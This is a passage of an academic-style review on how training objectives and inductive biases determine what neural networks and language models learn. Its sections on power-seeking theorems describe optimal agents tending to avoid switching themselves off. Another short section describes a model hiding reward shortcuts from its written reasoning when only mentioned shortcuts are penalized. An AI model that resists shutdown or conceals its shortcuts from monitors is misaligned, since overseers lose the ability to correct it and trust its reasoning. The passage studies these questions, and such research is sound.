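D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem is widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

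β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data therefore reveal only the difference between β and 1/D. Suppose that infections grow by 10 percent a day. This fits β = 0.3 with an infectious period of 5 days, and it fits β = 0.15 with a period of 20 days. But in the first case about 6 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30 percent. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

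When a task is underspecified, copies of a network with the same loss can fail in different ways. In another common kind of failure, the training data reward the wrong behavior. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink before photographing them, so a network that diagnoses skin cancer can lower its loss by detecting ink. Anyone who knew about the ink could predict this failure from the objective and the data, and every well-trained copy should share it.

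This can happen even with simple models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection of nearly equivalent variants. The models did about equally well on new people from the mostly British training population, but their accuracy varied much more on other people in the same database. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the British data would hardly have helped to find one that was accurate for the other people.

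They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9 percent and varied by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the copies differed substantially in how well they classified altered images.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make nearly perfect predictions without learning the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen.

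Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

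The original objective scored only positions, which can be predicted without forces. Johannes Kepler did so in the seventeenth century by fitting ellipses. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Some reconstructed boards were wrong, but these often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

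One limitation of these tests is that they measure how a network adapts to a new task. A network might use a law internally to predict positions but fail to reuse it when it learns about forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside networks trained on a simpler version of the problem. They found that the solution depended on how many past positions the network could use:

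| Quantity that can be read from the network | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (Newton's approach) | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse (Kepler's approach) | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse well. Networks that saw more past positions also made smaller errors, so a developer who wanted only the lowest loss would have chosen one of them and got a network that fits ellipses, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would cope with truly unfamiliar situations.

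### What does "simple" mean for a network?

Researchers usually explain the behavior that training data don't determine by simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simple functions when complicated ones would fit equally well. They measure simplicity in several ways, which makes behavior harder to predict from this bias.

One way to study how a network behaves beyond its training data is to set its weights at random and see which function results. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), most settings produce fairly simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. But this bias toward simplicity depends on the network's design. When Mingard's group changed how the networks were set up, the bias weakened and the networks generalized worse.

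A second measure is program length, which the loss-complexity formula also uses. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and almost any function has a short program in some language. The choice of architecture may matter for a network in much the same way.

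Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that the preferred rule changes with the design. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data. A network could check whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or whether they were properly nested. The string "(())" passes both tests and "(()" fails both. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like these, where the two rules agree. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each parenthesis but is not properly nested.

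Most networks clearly followed one rule or the other. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks favored it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in networks with two. Which rule is simpler therefore seems to depend on the network.

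Some one-layer networks accepted the unfamiliar strings whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They couldn't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the bad ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, even a complete description of how a network handles its training data might not be enough to predict what it will do on other data.

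The simple rule may not be the right one, even when everyone agrees on what is simple. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that if a training set has only two positive examples, a list of those two can be shorter than the general rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that classical learning theory proves a link between good generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but that nobody has proved such a link for a single model's simplicity.

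### Forecasting from inductive bias

Knowing a network's architecture, and not just its objective, makes it possible to predict some of its failures before any training. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so they compute functions made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes what happens when such a network learns the curve x² from examples between −3 and 3. Within that range, the pieces follow the curve closely. Beyond it, there are no data to produce another bend, so the last piece continues in a straight line. If that piece has a slope of 5.5, the network's answer for x = 6 will be about 9 + 3 × 5.5, or 25.5, instead of 36.

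For richer tasks, researchers can measure simplicity by how quickly a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network trained on N examples uses the feature with the lowest value of

K + N × E,

where K is the cost of learning the feature, in bits, and E is the extra loss per example from relying on it instead of on the best possible predictor. This is a similar trade-off to the one in the loss-complexity formula. To measure K, they train networks on data in which only that feature is useful, and add up the extra loss until the network has learned it. A feature is therefore simple if a network needs few examples to learn it.

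Suppose an image's color takes 100 bits to learn and has an extra loss of 0.5 bits, its shape takes 2,000 bits and has an extra loss of 0.1 bits, and a set of watermarks takes 20,000 bits and has no extra loss. The table gives the total for each feature.

| Training examples | Color | Shape | Watermarks | Feature the network should use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,100 | 20,000 | Color |
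| 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,000 | 20,000 | Shape |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 102,000 | 20,000 | Watermarks |

If the designer cares about shape, both too little and too much data are bad. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colors and watermarks. Across their experiments, the predicted number of examples at which networks switched features correlated with the observed number at 0.976.

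This predicts how networks will behave when features that were correlated in training no longer are, but someone must first list the candidate features and train networks on each of them. The theory also assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, while real networks shifted gradually from one to the next. If two features predict the training labels equally well, their extra losses are the same, and the formula implies that the network will keep using the simpler one however much data it gets.

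Li and colleagues also tried to forecast networks' behavior by looking inside them after training. In some networks, certain attention units marked the places in a familiar string where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with at least one such unit usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But disabling one type of these units made networks follow the rule more often, so a unit's presence can help researchers predict which rule a network will follow even if the unit doesn't help carry out that rule. The team could make these forecasts because it had hundreds of similar networks to compare, which nobody has for a large commercial model.

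### The agent that ran past the coin

The same problem arises when training maximizes a reward. Two policies that act identically in every training situation earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the network learns.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

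In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it 55.5 percent of the time. A normally trained agent got the coin only 3.6 percentage points more often, perhaps only because it was better at staying alive.

Unlike the copies of BERT, Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved consistently across random seeds. Someone who had already trained one agent could therefore predict how others would behave, but could not have predicted it from the reward alone. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Following color and following shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for color must have come from the network's inductive bias.

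Small changes to the training levels had large effects. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in 2 percent of training levels. In such training, an agent that always ran to the end would have missed less than 1 percent of the available reward, assuming it ran into the coin by accident about as often as the baseline agent did. A weak incentive was therefore enough for agents to learn to fetch the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin was placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level at test time.

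Weak incentives don't always work so well. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, an agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. When the researchers spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though doing so was no longer the best strategy in training.

### What optimal agents would do

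Some arguments about the dangers of AI begin with what an optimal agent would do. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires staying on. An optimal agent therefore stays on in three quarters of the assignments, although none of them rewards staying on for its own sake.

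Alex Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. They measure power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. If the rewards of the outcomes are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. That is 1/2 for the agent that switches itself off, which has one outcome, and 3/4 for the agent that stays on, which can choose among three.

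The theorems aren't true by definition, because the same paper has examples in which an action leads to more power but is no more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results from optimal to nearly optimal behavior.

Applying these results to a trained agent requires two more assumptions. First, the reward must be typical of the reward functions counted in the theorem, and it may not be, because developers choose rewards for particular purposes. Second, the agent must be close to optimal in the situation in question. The CoinRun agent was nearly optimal on its training levels but far from optimal when the coin moved. If an agent never had a chance to switch itself off in training, it could earn the highest possible training reward whether it would later switch itself off or stay on.

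### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that people were wrong to assume that agents trained with reward would want reward. He called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

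The argument rests on what reward does in training. In the simplest method of the relevant kind, after an agent takes action a in situation s, the training program changes the weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward that followed, π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that would most increase the logarithm of that probability. A high reward makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it just did. It doesn't have to represent the reward anywhere, any more than a network trained under log loss has to represent the loss.

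Training also adjusts the agent only in response to actions it takes. If the agent could get reward by pressing a button but never tries it, that reward can't make pressing it more likely. So even a long training run may leave the agent far from the behavior that would earn the most reward.

Critics reply by pointing to other training methods. Some programs learn to predict how much reward each action will bring and then choose the action with the highest prediction, and these seem to pursue reward, or at least predicted reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's actions directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

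Some of the disagreement is about words, because "optimization target" can mean what the training program maximizes or what the trained network pursues. The program maximizes reward. Whether the network pursues reward depends on what it does when getting reward and doing the task require different actions. If no such situation occurred in training, we can't answer the question from the reward alone. Turner is therefore right that getting a lot of reward doesn't make an agent a reward optimizer. But the same reasoning doesn't show that the agent isn't one, because an agent that pursued reward would have behaved the same way during training.

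Planning with predicted reward doesn't remove the problem either, because the predictions also have to extend beyond the training data. Langosco and colleagues' agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, both parts had learned to rely on something other than the coin, and each relied on something different. A planner that used such estimates could also run past the coin.

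### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

All of these examples involve narrow tasks or narrow training data. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued that a network of a given size should have fewer ways to do a hard task than an easy one. They called this the contravariance principle. It would help explain why networks trained to recognize images develop internal responses similar to those in the brain's visual areas.

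Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved versions of this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose that two networks solve the same task, and that a linear formula converts the outputs of one network's units into those of the other's at two neighboring layers. Let d be the number of units in the first of these layers, and let m be the fewest that a network of that design needs to solve the task. Then at least a fraction m/d of the units in one network have a counterpart in the other that responds identically, apart from a change of scale. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 of the units match. They also proved that if two networks without redundant units agree at the final layer, they almost always agree at the earlier ones.

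Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it remains to be shown whether real networks and brains are free of redundancy, and whether learning avoids the rare exceptions to the second theorem. Unused units matter most for unfamiliar inputs. A network that swaps its labels for cats and dogs when a pixel turns yellow could use a unit that switches on only for yellow. This unit would never switch on in training, so it would count as unused, and the first theorem covers only units that the task uses. Two networks could therefore match in every used unit and still disagree about photos with yellow pixels. Ruling this out requires an assumption about inductive bias, namely that training removes unused units.

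Still, there is evidence that more demanding training data can narrow the choice. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on a task with a general rule. In some versions, particular symbols always played the same role, so a model could succeed by remembering each symbol's role. When the researchers reversed the roles, models trained this way on 100 symbols failed. Models trained on a larger set of symbols followed the rule, even when every symbol had kept the same role throughout training. Remembering the roles would still have worked perfectly during training, but there were many more to remember.

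### Do large models converge?

If a related hypothesis is right, the problem might shrink as models improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they measured this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. For example, a vision model might treat photos of a cat and a dog as similar, and a language model might do the same with their captions.

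*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the models are converging toward. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) goes beyond comparing internal representations and examines the internal directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word or image label. A single rotation approximately converted one model's directions into another's, including those for words the researchers hadn't used to find the rotation. When they converted a word's direction this way and fed it to an image generator, the object in the picture changed.

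Other tests are less favorable. Similarity scores can be high for uninteresting reasons, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the evidence. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), it compares the scores with those for randomly paired inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. On a common measure of similarity, the trained models scored 0.612 but models with random weights scored 0.864, so much of the similarity must come from shared architecture. The trained models were more alike in the stages that process the input than in those that lead to an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

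Even real convergence might not make behavior on unfamiliar inputs predictable. The 100 copies of BERT started with identical weights except in the final layer, so they initially represented every sentence the same way. After brief training on the same examples, some copies could fairly often tell who had visited whom, and others never could.

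## How far does the training objective predict large language models?

A large language model is much harder to predict from its training objective than a small network trained on coin flips. Its optimum is unknown, outsiders usually can't see the training data, and developers train the same network on several objectives in turn. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues nevertheless made predictions by starting from next-word prediction, which takes up most of a language model's training, and asking which tasks it should make unexpectedly hard.

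### Why likely answers should be easier

Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" For a given shift, each coded message has exactly one original, so it shouldn't matter for decoding whether that original is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words.

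But a language model gives probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a candidate for the original text. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the coded message would be if that candidate were the original. The second, the prior, is how common the candidate is as a piece of text.

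For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so the prior makes no difference. The loss-optimal predictor would therefore decode strange sentences as accurately as ordinary ones, at least if the people who wrote the coded messages made no mistakes. McCoy and colleagues needed a second premise to predict a difference in accuracy, namely that the network has learned the cipher imperfectly and assigns some likelihood to wrong answers.

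Suppose a network gives the correct answer a likelihood of 0.9 and a near miss a likelihood of 0.1. If the two are equally common in text, the correct answer gets 90 percent of the probability. If the near miss is 100 times as common, the correct answer gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 8 percent. The table repeats the calculation for networks that have learned the cipher to different degrees.

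| Likelihood of the correct answer (the near miss has the rest) | Both equally common | Near miss 10 times as common | Near miss 100 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The objective explains the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on how well the network learned the cipher, and nobody can calculate how well it learned from the objective. McCoy and colleagues did predict where learning would be poor. They expected a network to do worse on rare tasks than on common tasks of the same difficulty, because it sees few examples of the rare ones. They expected unusual inputs to cause errors less often than rare tasks do, because networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones.

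### Eleven tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, and in nine of them compared more and less probable cases. The table shows some of GPT-4's results; the counting figures come from Ku and colleagues. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay".

| Task | More probable case | Accuracy | Less probable case | Accuracy |
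|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Jumbled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Jumbled words | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumbled words | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumbled words | 2% |
| Count letters | 30 letters | 97% | 29 letters | 17% |
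| Spell a word from a list of words | Using first letters | 76% | Using second letters | 3% |
| Convert a number | × 9/5, + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Give a birthday | Often-mentioned person | 99% | Rarely mentioned person | 23% |

The other two tasks tested related predictions. One used multiplication problems to test sensitivity to wording. The other used a cipher that replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbor on a keyboard, to test whether a system with no body would struggle with it. GPT-4 got every sentence in the cipher task wrong.

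Several comparisons count against the explanation that the less probable cases are simply harder. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use online to hide spoilers). GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent on these three and below 3 percent on all the others. Sorting numbers provides a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 percent on them.

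Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting each letter by 13 places both encodes and decodes a message. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21 percent. To encode a sentence correctly, it had to produce gibberish instead of English.

GPT-4's mistakes also fit the Bayesian account. When the correct answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons", it replaced "chanted" with "changed". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If a network assigns about the same likelihood to the input under every candidate, its answer depends on the prior, which is high for famous quotations.

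*Embers of autoregression* (2024), the journal version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The models did significantly better when the answer was more probable in every case but two. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on the shift cipher, which it failed completely, and Claude 3 on forming words from first letters, where probability had no clear effect. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method. Contrary to the prediction, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text might have contained a different mix of documents.

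Marcus and Davis had complained that Bayesian modelers picked tasks on which people do well. McCoy and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which they expected language models to make errors. This can show that one kind of case is harder than another, which is all they claimed, but it doesn't show how often language models fail in ordinary use. In the journal version, they also concede that other objectives would probably produce the same effects. Any system that models text should be sensitive to how common a sentence is, and any statistical learner should do better on tasks it has seen more often. The results therefore support reasoning from how a system was trained, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

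### Models that reason before they answer

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained with rewards to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

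How common the task was mattered much less than before. On the original pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions, often close to 100 percent. A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". The model also wrote far more reasoning when it spelled words from second letters than from first letters, even though its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9 and 100 percent).

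This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts. Working through a message letter by letter should greatly reduce the likelihood a model gives to wrong answers. In the earlier table, when the near miss is 100 times as common, raising the correct answer's likelihood from 0.9 to 0.999 raises its probability from 8 to 91 percent, so the prior has a smaller effect but still has some. McCoy and colleagues also suggest that o1 might favor lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

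That test appears to be the last direct rerun of the experiments, and language models have improved enormously since October 2024. How much of the effect remains in the leading models of late 2026 is therefore unknown. Several studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence:

- *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of writing better instructions for language models. On shift ciphers, the new instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet.
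- Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked three small models which shift had produced strings of random letters. Nothing in the strings favored any shift, but all three models preferred some shifts to others. Two Gemma 3 models favored small shifts, while Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large ones.
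- In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96 percent on standard probability exercises and 59 percent on counterintuitive ones.
- *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had models count things in pictures that contradicted general knowledge. They often gave the correct count a probability near zero, but a few examples in the prompt raised it dramatically.

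The probability exercises are weaker evidence than the ciphers, because counterintuitive problems may be harder for any solver. The three models also differed in which shifts they preferred, which is more puzzling. If the frequencies in web text had determined these preferences, they should have been similar. The differences must come from something else, such as the exact mix of text or the later stages of training.

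### Each later stage adds an objective

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues left the later training stages out of their analysis because next-word prediction takes much longer. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimization a model has gone through.

A typical language model goes through several more training stages after it has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss, but on examples of good answers. Preference tuning raises the probability of answers that people or other models rank higher. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some check, such as correct solutions to math problems. Each stage has its own objective and its own training distribution.

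A new objective doesn't simply replace the old one, because each stage starts from the network that the last one produced. Some training programs also penalize the network for moving away from its starting point. Suppose a stage maximizes the average reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier network, measured with natural logarithms. The best possible network then gives each answer a probability proportional to

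p₀ × e^(R/b),

where p₀ is the answer's probability before the stage and R is its reward. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the earlier network as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence.

For example, suppose a near miss starts out 100 times as probable as the correct answer, and only the correct answer earns a reward of 1. The correct answer's final probability is 7 percent if b is 0.5 and 99.5 percent if b is 0.1. Whether the first objective still shows in the finished model can therefore depend on the value of b, which developers rarely publish.

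A later training stage can also change behavior that isn't part of its objective. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tracked how language models interpret the word "some" during training. "Some guests left" usually suggests that others stayed, though it is literally true even if everyone left. Before the later stages, the model OLMo-3 chose the usual reading in 75.6 percent of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning cut this to 39.7 percent, while the figure was 78.2 percent after reinforcement learning on math from the same starting point. In another model, Tülu-3, the drop came with preference tuning, which cut the figure from 46.2 to 14.1 percent.

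The kind of training doesn't predict the direction of the change either. Similar training moved OLMo-3 and Qwen in opposite directions. A version of Qwen trained on another model's written reasoning chose the usual reading in 85.9 percent of cases, up from 41.0 percent before that training. To predict such side effects, someone would need to know a lot about the particular training examples and the network they changed.

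### Why language models make up facts

When asked for Jacques Hanegraaf's birthday, GPT-4 answered November 16, 1960, but he was born on December 14, 1960. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training objectives explain why language models give false answers like this instead of answering "I don't know."

Their argument begins with next-word prediction. Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text. A sentence that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 days a probability of about 1/365. But to write the sentence, it has to pick a date, and it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already traced such errors to statistics rather than to the transformer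 design or bad data.

Kalai and colleagues extend this by treating false statements as errors in a yes-or-no classification. A network that rarely produced false answers would also be good at distinguishing them from true ones, so a network must produce false answers if nothing in its training data separates them from true ones.

We can work out the connection exactly. Suppose a question has V right answers and W wrong ones, and the network gives the wrong ones a total probability of e. We can use the network to classify answers by accepting any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/W. We then test this classifier on a mixture in which half the answers are right, drawn in their natural proportions, and half are wrong, picked at random.

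1. Every wrong answer that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/W. The share of wrong answers that it accepts is therefore no more than the total probability the network gives to those answers.
2. The right answers that the judge rejects have a total probability of at most V/W. Suppose the network is calibrated, so that answers below the cutoff occur as often as its probabilities imply. Right answers can then often fall below the cutoff only if the network also gives a lot of probability to wrong answers there.

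Together, these limits mean that the judge's error rate, m, is at most (e + V/W) / 2, and therefore

e ≥ 2m − V/W.

For an unknown birthday, V is 1, W is 364 and the judge can only guess, so m is 1/2. The network's error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which agrees with the direct calculation. A network could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would not be calibrated, and log loss pushes networks toward calibration.

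Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the paper, which russabbott quotes in *Why language models hallucinate*, a guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the penalty for an error is k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

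This account of later training is plausible but hard to test from outside, because the companies don't publish their scoring rules. The theory predicts a cautious model if the penalty for errors is large enough and one that always guesses if there is no penalty. Unless someone measures the penalty separately, researchers can choose a value that fits almost any behavior, as they can with the cost of a sample in resource-rational analysis.

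### A penalty in the wrong place

A developer knows its own objectives, so it can make predictions that outsiders can't. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts on its tasks, but the training program penalizes only shortcuts that the model mentions in its written reasoning.

The model can avoid this penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the written reasoning, but only the second keeps any reward the shortcut brings. Someone who knew about the penalty would therefore expect shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning to become rarer and unmentioned ones more common. The prediction is the same whether or not trained models pursue reward. But the objective alone doesn't determine how often the model will give up the shortcut or leave it unmentioned, because that also depends on what the model tended to do before the penalty.

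### Do language models reason as Bayesians?

The best predictor of text would have to make good inferences about the world that the text describes, so one might ask whether language models approximate Bayesian reasoning in general. GPT-4 gave inconsistent probabilities for related events in the tests that Ku and colleagues describe. More recent models do much better on simple problems, especially when they reason before answering.

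*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated errors of belief from errors of decision. Models saw a set of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. They then estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case and, in a separate prompt, chose an action given how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.7, and the true probability is 0.6. A model that reports 0.8 and acts has made an error of belief, but its decision is right for that belief. If it reports 0.6 and still acts, the error is in the decision.

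When they reasoned first, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors on problems with at most one feature. With five features, Gemini and Claude made errors, mostly of belief. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even on the simplest problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities, it still chose the matching action only 87 to 90 percent of the time.

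Some of the errors of belief may reflect a different assumption rather than bad reasoning. The prompt didn't say that the true probability depended only on *how many* features were present. When Sun and colleagues instead calculated the probability from *which* features were present, the errors shrank. As with Wason's cards, whether an answer counts as a mistake depends partly on how the solver understood the problem.

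The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the numbers in it. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a rough estimate of an average along with one, two or four examples. The best way to combine them is to weight each source by its reliability, the same rule as for sight and touch. In one condition with four examples, the estimate should have had a weight of 0.20. When the prompt called it an earlier estimate with a stated standard error, 99 percent of the answers that came with reasoning were close to the Bayesian answer. When the prompt used "give or take" instead, the model gave the estimate a weight of 0.72, and with a "±" sign, 0.93. The shorter wordings leave the meaning of the margin more open to interpretation, but few people would expect a "±" sign to leave four examples with almost no weight.

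Models also seem better at interpreting evidence than at choosing which evidence to collect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One special button shows red 90 percent of the time, the others show red half the time, and the player has between 2 and 15 presses to find the special one. A single red raises the chance that the pressed button is special from 25 to 37.5 percent, and a single green lowers it to about 6 percent. Some buttons are temporarily unavailable on each turn, and the best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be special.

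An optimal player wins 67.8 percent of these games, while people and the best language models won about 61 percent. In eight models tested both ways, longer reasoning reduced the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. With longer reasoning, several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people, but every model chose its presses less well than people did.

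### Training for Bayesian answers

If a model's reasoning falls short, a developer can reward better reasoning directly. Sun and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning. For a reported probability p and a true probability p*, one reward was

1 − (p − p*)²,

which is highest when the two are equal. This improved the models' beliefs, but not necessarily their decisions. A reward for good decisions improved the decisions without a corresponding improvement in beliefs. Rewarding both improved both, although the gains depended on asking the questions in the same format as in training. This is largely what the objectives would lead one to expect, because a reward that scores only the decision puts no direct pressure on the stated probability.

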